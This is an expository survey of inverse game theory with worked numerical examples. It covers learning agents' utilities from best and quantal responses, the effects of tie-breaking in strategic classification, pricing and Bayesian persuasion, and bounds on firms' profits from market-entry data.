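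### What best responses leave hidden

Changing C's payoffs from (0, 3) to (−2, 4) leaves the best response the same at every belief. If *p* is the probability of R, C's expected payoff becomes 6*p* − 2, which still equals B's payoff of 2 when *p* is 2/3. A is therefore still best below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. But A and C now tie at 5/9 instead of 1/2. The mediator never sees this comparison between A and C, because B is better than both at those beliefs.

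| Probability of R | Best response in both versions | Possible quantal responses to "A" if C pays (0, 3) | Possible quantal responses to "A" if C pays (−2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | A | A |
| 0.4 | B | A, B | A, B |
| 0.52 | B | A, B, C | A, B |
| 0.6 | B | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.8 | C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The change doubles the gaps between C and B, from −2 and 1 to −4 and 2. Any other positive multiple would also fit, and the tie between A and C could then be anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. If B became unavailable, an agent with a belief of 0.52 would play C in the original version and A in the new one. A mediator could not predict which, even after seeing the agent's best response to every possible belief while B was available.

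Alanqary and colleagues describe the hidden part geometrically. Plotted again as points whose coordinates are their payoffs against L and R, the actions A, B and C are corners on the outer boundary of a shape. The slopes of the lines from A to B and from B to C correspond to the beliefs at which each pair of actions ties. Best responses reveal these slopes but not the lengths of the lines. For example, moving C from (0, 3) to (−2, 4) doubles the length of the line from B to C without changing its slope.

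In general, two sets of utilities are indistinguishable exactly when their outer boundaries have the same labelled corners and face in the same directions. Only the part of the boundary that faces some possible belief counts, and since probabilities cannot be negative, the rest can change freely. If the others have more than two combinations of actions, the shape has more dimensions, but the condition is the same.

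*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) had already given an algebraic condition that holds for almost all games. If two actions tie for best at some belief, best responses determine the payoff gaps between them up to a scale factor, which may differ from pair to pair. Morris and Ui add that best responses always leave some freedom in the payoffs in games with diminishing marginal returns. For instance, a firm choosing among low, medium and high output never finds low and high equally good and medium worse.

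This freedom disappears in other games. Suppose the opponent has a third action, S, against which A and C both yield 3 and B yields 0. If L and R are equally likely and S has a probability above 1/7, A and C tie for best, so the mediator sees that comparison too. The gaps between A and B and between B and C must add up to the gaps between A and C, which forces the three scale factors to be equal. The negative result, that best responses fail to identify the game, therefore holds for some games but not all.

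Checking whether two games have the same best responses is computationally easy in this setting, because the mediator can correlate the other players' actions in any way. Tewolde and Conitzer (2021) prove that the same check is co-NP-hard for games with three or more players who randomize independently, so it is probably infeasible for large games.

### Why quantal responses reveal more

If the mediator recommends A, a quantal-response agent sometimes plays C once C does at least as well as A, even though B is better than both. The mediator can then make the missing comparison between A and C. Alanqary and colleagues prove that in almost every game without weakly dominated actions, quantal responses determine the utilities up to strategic equivalence, with an unknown scale factor for each agent.

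The proof first compares actions in pairs. The mediator recommends A and raises the probability of R until C starts to appear, at 1/2. C yields less utility than A against L and more against R, so a tie at even odds means that the loss and the gain are equal. A and B tie at 1/3, so switching from A to B gains twice as much against R as it loses against L. B and C tie at 2/3, so switching from B to C gains half as much against R as it loses against L.

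The mediator now knows the payoff gaps for each pair up to an unknown factor, and these factors must be consistent with one another. Switching from A to B changes the payoffs by (−*x*, 2*x*), and switching from B to C changes them by (−2*y*, *y*), so the total change from A to C is (−*x* − 2*y*, 2*x* + *y*). The loss and gain are the same size only if *x* = *y*. If C pays (−2, 4), the tie at 5/9 instead requires a loss-to-gain ratio of 5 to 4, which gives *y* = 2*x*. Only the overall scale remains unknown, because the mediator has no payments to measure it with.

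This argument works only if each comparison between two actions reverses at some belief. Suppose an agent has only two actions, A, which pays (3, 0), and D, which pays (3, −1). D never does better than A, so the mediator cannot tell whether D's second payoff is −1 or −100. Excluding weakly dominated actions avoids this problem, but the condition is stricter than necessary. If B and C were also available, comparing D with them would reveal how far D's second payoff is below A's.

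Alanqary and colleagues also state that their condition makes every action a best response to some recommendation. This is not quite right, because the condition excludes only actions that a single other action weakly dominates. If B has utility 1 in both columns, for example, the coin toss between A and C dominates it but neither action alone does, so B meets the condition but is never a best response. The proof for quantal responses is unaffected because it uses only pairs of actions. But the geometric description of best responses assumes that every action is a corner of the boundary.

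The mediator finds each tie by binary search on the announced probabilities. With *n* agents, at most *m* actions each and *M* combinations of actions, it needs on the order of *mnM* log(1/ε) different announcements to learn the gaps, up to scale, to precision ε. With three agents and four actions each, the mediator runs 15 searches for each of an agent's six pairs of actions, or 270 in total, compared with 144 for a principal who could pay. The extra factor of *m* arises because the mediator compares every pair of actions, while the principal compares each action only with the best one. Much of this work looks avoidable, because once the mediator has compared A with every other action, one further tie per action would usually be enough to make the scale factors consistent.

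The bound counts announcements, and each one may take many rounds. The mediator has to repeat an announcement until it sees the deviation in question or can safely conclude that the agent will never make it. This takes at most *m* exp(β*G*) ln(1/δ) rounds, where *G* is the largest gap in utilities and δ is the accepted chance of error. With four actions, a largest gap of 1 and a 1% chance of error, that is about 50 rounds if β is 1 but about 406,000 if β is 10. More rational agents, which have a higher β, reveal their utilities more slowly, and perfectly rational ones never reveal them fully.

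*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) reports a similar pattern in games where a leader moves first and a follower responds. Its method learns efficiently from imperfectly rational behaviour, although similar problems with perfectly rational agents are statistically or computationally intractable.

In Alanqary and colleagues' model, the mediator learns about an agent's utilities from a sudden change in behaviour. With β equal to 1, an agent told to play A will play C about 27% of the time when the probability of R is exactly 1/2, and never when it is slightly lower. People who make mistakes less often as the utility lost increases would instead change their behaviour gradually. With such people, a mediator who recorded only which actions occurred would underestimate the probability of R at which A and C are equally good.

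### If ties are arbitrary

If the agent breaks ties uniformly, the mediator can rule out constant payoffs even in the best-response model, because an indifferent agent would play A, B and C equally often after every announcement. If the agent can break ties arbitrarily, constant payoffs fit every possible record. For example, an indifferent agent could play A when the probability of R is below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 2/3, and C above 2/3. In the geometric picture, the lines between the corners can then have any length, including zero. If the line from B to C has zero length, the two actions have identical payoffs, and the agent's utilities don't explain why it switches between them at 2/3.

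An arbitrary tie-breaking rule can also hide an action that is best only in a tie. If B yields exactly 1.5, it ties with A and C at even odds and is worse than one of them at every other belief. Under the uniform rule, the agent plays B a third of the time at even odds, so the mediator learns that B yields exactly 1.5. Under an arbitrary rule, the agent may never play B, so the mediator learns only that B yields at most 1.5. Otherwise, arbitrary tie-breaking loses the mediator little information when the agent has a definite preference at almost every belief, because ties then occur only at boundaries such as 1/3 and 2/3, which the mediator can locate from the choices on either side.

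Quantal responses depend on the stronger assumption that the agent uses every worthwhile deviation with positive probability. If the agent could instead choose arbitrarily among the actions that do at least as well as the recommended one, it could always choose the best of them, and the mediator would again see only best responses. The observer of the mouse in the maze needed a similar assumption to recover every optimal policy.

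### Good advice without full knowledge

A mediator who only wants agents to follow its advice doesn't need most of this information. Alanqary and colleagues measure the mediator's regret as the total gain agents expect from deviating from its recommendations. Their algorithm keeps the set of utilities that fit the responses so far, picks a guess near the middle of the set, and recommends actions from a correlated equilibrium of the guessed game. If everyone obeys, regret is zero and the mediator keeps the same announcement.

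When an agent deviates from a recommendation, the choice shows that deviating did not lower the agent's expected payoff, whereas under the mediator's guess it could not have raised it. The mediator discards all the utilities under which the observed deviations would have been harmful on balance. It chooses each guess as the centre of gravity of a slightly enlarged version of the remaining set, so that each serious mistake removes a fixed share of the enlarged set's volume. This volume can never fall below that of the added margin, which limits the number of serious mistakes.

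Total regret over *T* rounds is at most on the order of *nM* log *T*, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles the bound, and average regret per round tends to zero. The result holds for both models of behaviour. It also holds under any tie-breaking rule, because the proof requires only that no agent deviates to an action with a lower expected payoff.

The low regret is possible because the hidden comparisons do not affect which recommendations the agent follows. The agent follows the same recommendations whether C's payoffs are (0, 3) or (−2, 4), so both versions have the same correlated equilibria. A mediator therefore does not need to learn where A and C tie to give advice that the agent will follow.

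Compliance doesn't guarantee the best outcome, though. In the stag hunt, the hunters obey whether the mediator tells both to hunt hares, which gives them 0.6 each, or stags, which gives them 1 each. Regret is zero in both cases. Regret also gives little weight to rare recommendations, since it multiplies the agent's gain from ignoring a recommendation by the probability that the mediator gives it. If an agent gains 0.5 by ignoring advice given once in a hundred rounds, this adds only 0.005 to regret.

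### Assuming that observed play is an equilibrium

Most earlier work on this inverse problem has no mediator to create beliefs and assumes that observed play is an equilibrium. For inferring utilities, an observed equilibrium is like a single announcement that everyone obeys. It shows that each agent's action is a best response to one particular belief, but not what that agent would do under other beliefs.

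*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows how to infer players' utilities with a linear programme. When the observer knows the probabilities of play, each condition for a correlated equilibrium is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. The inequalities can be solved efficiently even in games with many players, provided that a few parameters describe the utilities, as when drivers care only about congestion on each road. Observations from several games, such as the same road network with different roads closed on different days, add more inequalities. But if the observer also has to infer the structure of the game, such as which players affect one another, the problem becomes NP-hard.

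Utilities of zero satisfy all the inequalities, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each agent's parameters to add up to 1, but in some games this still allows constant utilities. To exclude these, they suggest choosing the parameters with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly spread the parameters are. However, equal numbers have the highest entropy among non-negative numbers with a fixed sum, so this rule would select the constant utilities. Alanqary and colleagues argue that responses outside equilibrium rule out many such trivial explanations, because agents with constant utilities would not react to a change in the announcement.

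Other methods also select one answer from those that fit. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) looks for weights on known features of the outcomes that make the observed actions consistent with a chosen type of equilibrium. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Game Theory*, choose among the candidate utilities for general games with many players. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to choose a single utility. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, require their prediction to leave agents with no more regret than the observed behaviour did, whatever the utility weights are. They pick the most random prediction that passes this test.

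Keeping the whole set of utilities raises a statistical problem. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses it for two players in Nash equilibrium. Suppose the opponent always plays L. If the agent always plays A, the observer can infer that B's payoff against L is no higher than A's. But if the agent plays B with even a 1 in 1,000 chance each round, equilibrium requires the two payoffs to be exactly equal. The observer would need about 4,600 rounds to have a 99% chance of seeing B at least once, and if B could be arbitrarily rare, no number of rounds would be enough.

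Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. Even then, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the set of payoffs. Alternatively, the observer can assume that play is only approximately an equilibrium. The set can then be learned without a minimum probability, but the number of observations needed rises as the permitted departure from equilibrium shrinks.

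This sharp distinction between rare and unused actions disappears if we assume that choice is noisy. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses noisily but correctly anticipates how often the other will choose each action. The model is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus to each player's objective. Every action has positive probability, and the ratio of two actions' frequencies reveals the difference in their expected payoffs, as with the Boltzmann-rational mouse.

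For example, if the original table is a zero-sum game with a noise parameter of 1, then in equilibrium the opponent plays L and R equally often, and the agent plays B about 1.65 times as often as A or C. An observer who knows the noise parameter can infer that B's expected payoff exceeds A's by 0.5 and that A and C have the same expected payoff. The opponent's indifference between L and R gives a third equation. But the table has six unknown payoffs, so many different tables satisfy all three equations.

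In general, one equilibrium with *m* actions for one player and *n* for the other gives *m* + *n* − 2 equations. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs depend linearly on a small number of known features. They prove that the weights are unique exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Their method needs only one equilibrium, but it relies on exact choice frequencies, a known noise parameter and correct beliefs. Alanqary and colleagues' mediator needs none of these, but it must be able to change its announcements, and the agents must believe them.

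## Classifiers, price menus and persuasion when ties are broken arbitrarily

A principal who pays agents loses almost nothing from a tie at the payment threshold, but an observer who only watches a mouse may never learn that it finds two chambers equally good. In the settings below, a decision-maker moves first by announcing a rule, a price list or a source of evidence. Someone else then responds with any of their best actions, and the first mover must accept that choice.

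Suppose a seller sets a price for a buyer who values an item at $10. At a price of exactly $10, the buyer is indifferent. If the buyer then buys, $10 is the best price. If the buyer refuses, no price is best, because any price below $10 can be raised slightly without losing the sale. Analysts usually avoid this problem by assuming that people break ties in favour of the first mover, here the seller. A best price then exists, and the assumption overstates what the seller can earn by only an arbitrarily small amount.

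In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one if the follower breaks them against the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites a result by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that justifies assuming favourable ties for most payoffs, because the leader can then get as close as it likes to the favourable-tie payoff however the follower breaks ties.

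Ties can be common despite this result. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) calls them "a fundamentally recurring situation" when a defender protects targets from an attacker. Suppose one guard has to cover a museum and a shop. The attacker gains 3 from robbing an unguarded museum, 1 from robbing an unguarded shop, and nothing from a guarded target. The defender would much rather lose the shop, so it guards the museum just often enough to divert the attacker, which is three quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker. The defender's optimisation leads to this tie, but the defender can break it by guarding the museum slightly more often. If the guard is there 76% of the time, the museum is worth 0.72 and the shop 0.76, so the attacker prefers the shop.

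### Classifying people who can change their features

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a problem in which ties cause more harm. A decision-maker, such as a lender or a university, judges applicants one at a time with a classifier, a rule that accepts some combinations of features and rejects others. Applicants see the rule and may change their features before they apply. A manipulation graph shows which changes are possible. Each point is a combination of features, and an arrow from one point to another means that an applicant at the first can move to the second. Applicants can also keep the features they have.

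The decision-maker sees only each applicant's final features and later learns whether the applicant was qualified. It makes a mistake when it accepts an unqualified applicant or rejects a qualified one. Some classifier in a known family would make no mistakes, even when all applicants respond to it, and the decision-maker has to find it.

An applicant who can reach an accepted point moves to one, and an applicant who can't is indifferent among all the points within reach. Earlier work assumed that such indifferent applicants stay where they are, but Shao and colleagues allow them to move.

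For example, suppose a lender sorts applicants into four credit profiles, A, B, C and Z. One of A, B and C is the good profile, meaning that people who start there repay their loans, but the lender does not know which one it is. Anyone with profile A, B or C can move to Z by closing their old accounts. Nobody can move back, and people who start at Z do not repay. The lender begins by rejecting everyone, and a person from the good profile applies. Under the standard tie rule, this person keeps their profile, so the lender's first mistake reveals the good profile. Under arbitrary tie-breaking, the person may move to Z. The lender then learns that it rejected someone who would have repaid, but not where they started, and this can happen any number of times.

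| Profiles the lender accepts | What the lender sees | Possible origins if indifferent people stay | Possible origins if ties are arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, would repay | A | A |
| None | Z, would repay | Cannot happen | A, B or C |
| B | Z, would repay | Cannot happen | A or C |
| A, B and C | B, would not repay | B | B |

The third row allows only two origins because someone from B would have stayed there to be accepted. The last row suggests that the lender would do better to accept A, B and C and reject only Z. People from those three profiles then have a reason to stay, and each wrong acceptance rules out one profile. This strategy makes at most two mistakes, compared with one under the standard tie rule. With ten profiles instead of three, the numbers would be nine and one.

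Breaking ties arbitrarily causes harm when the lender wrongly rejects someone. When the lender wrongly accepts someone, it does not need to know where they started, because the correct rule would have rejected every point they could reach, including the one the lender saw.

### How many mistakes

Shao and colleagues' algorithm tracks every possible origin when the true ones are uncertain. It runs many copies, called experts, of an ordinary learning algorithm, each with its own weight and its own assumed history of the points' origins. It accepts a point if the experts that would accept it have more than a small share of the total weight.

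After a wrong acceptance, the algorithm gives the experts that supported it the point labeled as bad, and halves their weight. After a wrong rejection, it lists the applicant's possible origins and every point reachable from any of them. The correct rule must accept at least one of these points, so any expert that would reject them all is wrong. The algorithm replaces each such expert with several copies, one for each point on the list, and gives each copy its point labeled as good. The copies share half the old expert's weight, and one copy always receives the true history. In the lender's case, if a qualified applicant appears at Z after a blanket rejection, the algorithm lists all four profiles. The general algorithm keeps Z as a possible origin and relies on the experts to account for the fact that people from Z do not repay.

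The bound follows from comparing that copy's weight with the total. Let *k*ₒ be the largest number of points any one person can end up at, and *k*ᵢ the largest number of origins any one point can have. Write *K* for (*k*ₒ + 1)(*k*ᵢ + 1). Each mistake by the combined algorithm removes at least a fraction 1/(4*K*) of the total weight. Let *M* be the ordinary algorithm's mistake limit when nobody manipulates. The copy with the true history makes at most *M* mistakes, and each divides its weight by at most 2*K*. Since its weight cannot exceed the total, the combined algorithm makes at most 4*K* ln(2*K*)*M* mistakes.

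The smallest possible *M* is called the Littlestone dimension, *d*, of the family of classifiers. The table shows how the worst case grows for a decision-maker who does not randomise.

| Behaviour of applicants | Order of the number of mistakes |
|---|---|
| No manipulation | *d* |
| Manipulation, indifferent people stay | *k*ₒ*d* |
| Manipulation, arbitrary ties | between *k*ᵢ*k*ₒ*d* and *k*ᵢ*k*ₒ*d* ln(*k*ᵢ*k*ₒ) |

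The lower figure in the last row is for the hardest graphs. For the lender, *k*ₒ is 2, *k*ᵢ is 4 and *d* is 1, so the formula allows 204 mistakes, although two are enough. The bounds are informative about growth but much less so about small cases.

Shao and colleagues use a three-layer graph to prove that the extra factor of *k*ᵢ is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose one point at the top connects in both directions to three middle points, each of which leads to four end points of its own. The correct rule accepts only one end point. If the decision-maker rejects everyone, a qualified person from the middle can move to the top and reveal nothing about which end point is right. If it accepts the top or a middle point, an unqualified person from the top gets in, which also reveals nothing. It can therefore only accept end points and eliminate them one at a time, which may take 11 mistakes. If indifferent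 people stayed put, four mistakes would be enough, because the first wrong rejection would reveal the right middle point.

These are worst cases, in which applicants arrive in the least favorable order and break ties in the least favorable way. The assumption about ties is also open to objection, because closing an account takes some effort, and someone who knows that the lender will reject them either way has no reason to bother. Any disincentive to move, however small, restores the standard tie rule.

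The objection is weaker when applicants do not know the current rule, which is the case Shao and colleagues care about most. They assume applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one after it. A person from A who remembers that the lender once accepted Z may move to Z, even though the lender now rejects both A and Z. To the lender, this looks like an arbitrary choice between two rejected profiles.

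A decision-maker can limit the confusion by changing its rule less often. If γ is 0.9, a rule that has been in force for 11 rounds has at least 69% of the weight, so applicants rank every point it accepts above every point it rejects. The algorithm therefore waits for 12 mistakes before each update. In general, waiting multiplies the bound by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ). Shao and colleagues prove that this factor and *k*ᵢ are each unavoidable in some cases, but they have not yet proved that both can apply in full at once. They conclude that hiding a classifier to prevent manipulation can backfire. This conclusion rests on a comparison of guarantees, so it doesn't show whether secrecy would hurt a particular university.

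Their lower bounds do not cover decision-makers who randomise. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that the graph still matters when they do. For some graphs in which each point has up to Δ neighbours, any learner's expected number of mistakes over *T* rounds is at least on the order of *d*Δ or √(*Td*), whichever is smaller.

### Price menus

A seller who offers several options at different prices can also lose a lot of money to ties. Suppose half of all buyers value an item at 0.2 and half at 0.4. The seller offers a 50% chance of getting the item for 0.1, or the item for certain for 0.3. Low-value buyers gain nothing from the 50% chance, so they are indifferent between taking it and leaving. High-value buyers gain 0.1 from either option. If buyers break ties in the seller's favour, average revenue is 0.2. If buyers break ties against the seller, low-value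 buyers leave and high-value buyers take the cheaper option, so average revenue falls to 0.05.

A 1% discount solves the problem by lowering the prices to 0.099 and 0.297. Low-value buyers now gain 0.001 from the 50% chance, and high-value buyers gain 0.103 from the certain item, compared with 0.101 from the chance. Each buyer has a single best option, and revenue is 0.198.

Okumura (2026), in *Robust Learning with Private Information*, proves that a seller can always do this when there are finitely many options and types of buyer. The new price of each option is (1 − η)*p* + η²κ, where *p* is the old price, η is a small positive number and κ is a number between 0 and 1 that differs for every option. The proportional discount takes more off expensive options, so a buyer who was indifferent between two options now prefers the one that earns the seller more. The second term separates tied options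 that have the same price. If η is small enough, no option that was worse before becomes best. Okumura scales prices to be at most 1/2, so the seller loses at most η/2 in revenue and can make this loss as small as it likes by reducing η.

Removing ties can also help a seller learn. In an example from *Learning in Online Principal-Agent Interactions* (Han, Albert and Xu, 2023), the buyer can choose any probability *x* of getting the item, at a price that rises faster and faster with *x*. If the price is *x*²/2, a buyer with value *v* gains *vx* − *x*²/2, which is highest only at *x* = *v*. One choice therefore reveals the buyer's value exactly, whereas a seller who posts a single price each round has to search for it.

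But a unique best choice reveals someone's type only if different types choose differently. Han and colleagues prove that a leader with only two actions cannot always make them do so. Whatever menu of mixed strategies the leader offers, every type of follower does best at one of the menu's two extremes, so a single round cannot distinguish three types.

### Persuasion

A sender who can offer only information has less control over ties than a seller. In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, the sender commits in advance to a way of gathering evidence, and a receiver sees the result and acts. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. Suppose 25% of defendants are guilty. If the judge also convicts when indifferent, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that proves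 half the defendants innocent and leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that each of the others is guilty, so the conviction rate is 50%. If the judge acquits when indifferent, the prosecutor can leave the judge 51% sure instead, which lowers the conviction rate only to about 49%.

*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) changes the example by giving the judge two possible sentences for the guilty, life in prison or death, which the judge considers equally good. The prosecutor's payoff is 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for a death sentence. The original investigation is then worth 0.5 to the prosecutor if the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, and −0.5 if the judge breaks them against the prosecutor. In the latter case, the prosecutor can do no better than to gather no evidence and get 0. More evidence doesn't help, because the judge is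 indifferent between the two sentences however likely guilt is.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that tie-breaking does not affect the sender's payoff in a finite problem if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best action at some belief. Convicting and acquitting both meet this condition in the original example, but neither sentence does in the modified one.

Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, show why ties remain a problem for the sender even though real preferences are never exactly balanced. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and chooses which referees the recruiter hears from. The recruiter can reject the candidate, offer a short contract or offer a long one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to the candidate. Between the two contracts, the recruiter is indifferent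 if certain that the candidate is qualified and otherwise prefers the short one.

If ties are broken in the candidate's favour, the candidate should reveal everything and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if the recruiter likes the long contract even slightly less, they never offer it. The candidate's best plan is then to make the recruiter 75% confident, just enough to get a short contract, two thirds of the time. This plan has an expected payoff of only about 0.067. The candidate's expected payoff is the same if ties are broken against them.

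Gradwohl and colleagues prove that this agreement holds in every finite persuasion problem. The sender's best payoff does not depend on the tie-breaking rule if and only if tiny changes in the receiver's preferences have only tiny effects on that payoff. The same condition determines whether a sender who knows those preferences only approximately can get nearly the same payoff. This is true both when she plans for the worst case and when she tries to minimise her greatest possible regret.

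The condition is that some optimal plan uses only actions that meet two requirements. Each action must be best for the receiver over a whole region of beliefs, and the receiver must have no exact duplicate of it that the sender likes less at the belief in question. The sender can then shift the belief slightly into that region, where the receiver strictly prefers the action and continues to do so after small changes in preferences. The long contract fails the first requirement because it is best at only one belief, and the life sentence fails the second. In both cases, a small change in the receiver's preferences can eliminate the action, just as an unfavourable tie-breaking rule would.

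If the receiver's payoffs came from a continuous random distribution, failures would have probability zero. Gradwohl and colleagues caution against relying on this, since institutions do not choose payoffs at random. An official who fears blame for wrong approvals may approve an application only when certain, and otherwise pass it to a superior. Similarly, someone who has to give a prize to one of two people may be willing to compromise by tossing a coin only when the two claims are exactly equal. If the sender most wants the coin toss, the outcome depends on a tie that evidence cannot break in the sender's favor.

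### When the first mover can break a tie

The guard, the seller and the prosecutor with a single sentence all avoided trouble by moving slightly away from the tie. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) measures a leader's ability to do this by the inducibility gap, the largest number *G* such that, for every action of the follower, some strategy of the leader makes that action better for the follower than all the others by at least *G*. When the follower is indifferent between several actions, the leader can shift a fraction λ of its strategy towards the one that favours the action it wants. The follower then prefers that action by at least λ*G*, and the leader loses at most λ times the range of its own payoffs. In the guard's case *G* is 1, and moving from 75% to 76% is a shift of 0.04 towards always guarding the museum, so the shop became better by 0.04.

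When the gap is zero, ties are harmful only if the leader's plan depends on an action that the leader cannot make strictly best. For instance, if a judge has two equivalent ways to acquit and the prosecutor doesn't care which one the judge uses, the tie does not matter.

The lender cannot break ties with a published rule that only accepts or rejects, since all rejected profiles are equally bad for the applicant. It could break them if it published chances of acceptance and applicants had to choose a profile before the draw. For example, it could offer A, B and C a 1% chance each and Z none. People would then stay where they started, and the lender would find the good profile with about one expected mistake, as under the standard tie rule. This works only because nobody can move from Z to A. If they could, people from both profiles would choose whichever had the higher chance, and the lender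 again could not tell where they had started.

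## Market entry by competing firms

A firm deciding whether to enter a market is rarely exactly indifferent, so ties matter much less here than they did for the lender or the prosecutor. The analyst's main difficulty is again that nobody recorded what each firm expected its rival to do. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, ask how much an analyst can learn about firms' profits without assuming that those expectations were correct.

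In the first example, two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Each firm knows both firms' profits. For each of many separate markets, the analyst sees only which firms entered. Each cell of the table lists firm 1's profit first and firm 2's second.

| | Firm 2 stays out | Firm 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays out | 0, 0 | 0, *t*₂ |
| Firm 1 enters | *t*₁, 0 | *t*₁ − *d*, *t*₂ − *d* |

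A firm earns its monopoly profit, *t*, if it enters alone. The rival's entry reduces that profit by the competition effect, *d*. Suppose *d* is 0.5 and the two firms' monopoly profits vary from market to market, independently of each other and uniformly between −1 and 1.

### Nine kinds of market

A weak firm, whose monopoly profit is negative, should stay out whatever its rival does. A strong firm, whose monopoly profit is above 0.5, should enter whatever its rival does. A marginal firm, whose monopoly profit is between 0 and 0.5, should enter if it is sure the rival will stay out, and stay out if it is sure the rival will enter. Half of all firms are weak, a quarter are marginal and a quarter are strong. There are nine kinds of market, because each of the two firms can be any of the three types.

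| | Firm 2 weak | Firm 2 marginal | Firm 2 strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 weak | Neither enters (25%) | Firm 2 alone, after two rounds (12.5%) | Firm 2 alone (12.5%) |
| Firm 1 marginal | Firm 1 alone, after two rounds (12.5%) | Any outcome (6.25%) | Firm 2 alone, after two rounds (6.25%) |
| Firm 1 strong | Firm 1 alone (12.5%) | Firm 1 alone, after two rounds (6.25%) | Both enter (6.25%) |

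One round of deletion determines the outcome in the four corners, where each firm has a dominant action. If only one firm is marginal, that firm has to predict what its rival will do, so the analyst needs a second round. A marginal firm facing a strong one stays out only because it expects the strong firm to enter. If both are marginal, further rounds delete nothing. Each firm enters only if it expects the other to stay out, so both may enter and lose money, or neither may enter.

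Adding up the cells gives the range of frequencies that each assumption allows.

| Outcome | One round | Rationalizability | Nash, mixing allowed | Nash, pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | 6.25% to 25% | 6.25% to 12.5% | 6.25% to 7.8% | 6.25% |
| Neither enters | 25% to 56.25% | 25% to 31.25% | 25% to 26.6% | 25% |
| Firm 1 alone | 12.5% to 37.5% | 31.25% to 37.5% | 31.25% to 37.5% | 31.25% to 37.5% |

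In a pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly one of two marginal firms enters, but the theory does not determine which, so the last column still has a range for firm 1 alone.

### Are two rounds as good as equilibrium?

Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer state that with two rounds of reasoning the possible outcomes coincide with those of Nash equilibrium, "and thus econometric restrictions are the same". They mean Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies. Two marginal firms have a third equilibrium, in which each enters with the probability that makes its rival break even on average by entering. That probability is *t*/0.5 if the rival's monopoly profit is *t*. If both monopoly profits are 0.25, for example, each firm enters half the time, and all four outcomes are equally likely. Any outcome can therefore occur between marginal firms under either assumption, so the first half of the statement is right.

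The second half does not follow, because equilibrium also determines how often the firms enter. In the mixed equilibrium, both firms enter a quarter of the time, averaged over all pairs of marginal firms. Even if every such pair mixes, both firms enter in only about 7.8% of markets, which is the 6.25% with two strong firms plus a quarter of the 6.25% with two marginal firms. Rationalizability allows 12.5%. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (2026) uses the same formula for the mixing probabilities and, like the calculation here, does not specify which equilibrium the firms play.

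The original statement can still hold under either of two assumptions. Kline and Tamer (2010), in *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games*, point out that firms' random draws might be correlated across markets, for example if a firm bases its decisions everywhere on the same sunspots. Both firms could then happen to enter nearly all the marginal markets, and the 7.8% limit would no longer hold. They add that the limit also does not apply if the mixing probabilities only describe each firm's uncertainty about its rival.

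The other way is to drop the assumption that the analyst knows how profits are distributed. Kline and Tamer ask how often firm 1 would enter if a regulator fixed firm 2's decision. They assume only that a rival's entry never raises a firm's profit and that no firm is exactly indifferent. Suppose both firms enter in 6.25% of markets, neither enters in 25%, and each enters alone in about 34.4%. Firm 1 then enters in 40.6% of markets overall. It would enter in at most 40.6% if firm 2 always entered, and in at least 40.6% if firm 2 always stayed out. The true figures in this example are 25% and 50%. These wide bounds are the same whether the analyst assumes one round of reasoning or Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies.

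Equilibrium adds so little here because, with no limits on profits, firms that randomize may enter almost every time. If each firm would earn 1 alone and lose 0.01 when both enter, each randomizing firm enters with a probability of about 99%. Two firms may therefore enter a market that is profitable for only one.

Kline and Tamer also find a case where assuming equilibrium adds a lot of information. Suppose firms never randomise, and in each market entering alone would be profitable for both firms or for neither, and the same is true of entering together. Under Nash equilibrium, the share of markets where two firms can make money then equals the share with two entrants. Under two rounds of reasoning, it can be anything from zero to that share. But in the numerical example the firms' profits are independent, so entry is sometimes profitable for only one of them. An analyst who assumed otherwise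 would conclude that firm 1 could profitably face a rival in 6.25% of markets, when the true figure is 25%.

### From entry frequencies to the competition effect

Now suppose the analyst knows that monopoly profits are uniform between −1 and 1, but does not know *d*. If *d* is at most 1, both firms are strong in a share (1 − *d*)²/4 of markets, and both are marginal in a share *d*²/4. The table shows which values of *d* fit a given frequency of joint entry if the analyst uses no other information.

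| Markets where both enter | One round | Rationalizability | Nash, mixing allowed | Nash, pure strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6, or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | at least 0.368 | at least 0.368 | 0.368 to 0.4 | 0.368 |
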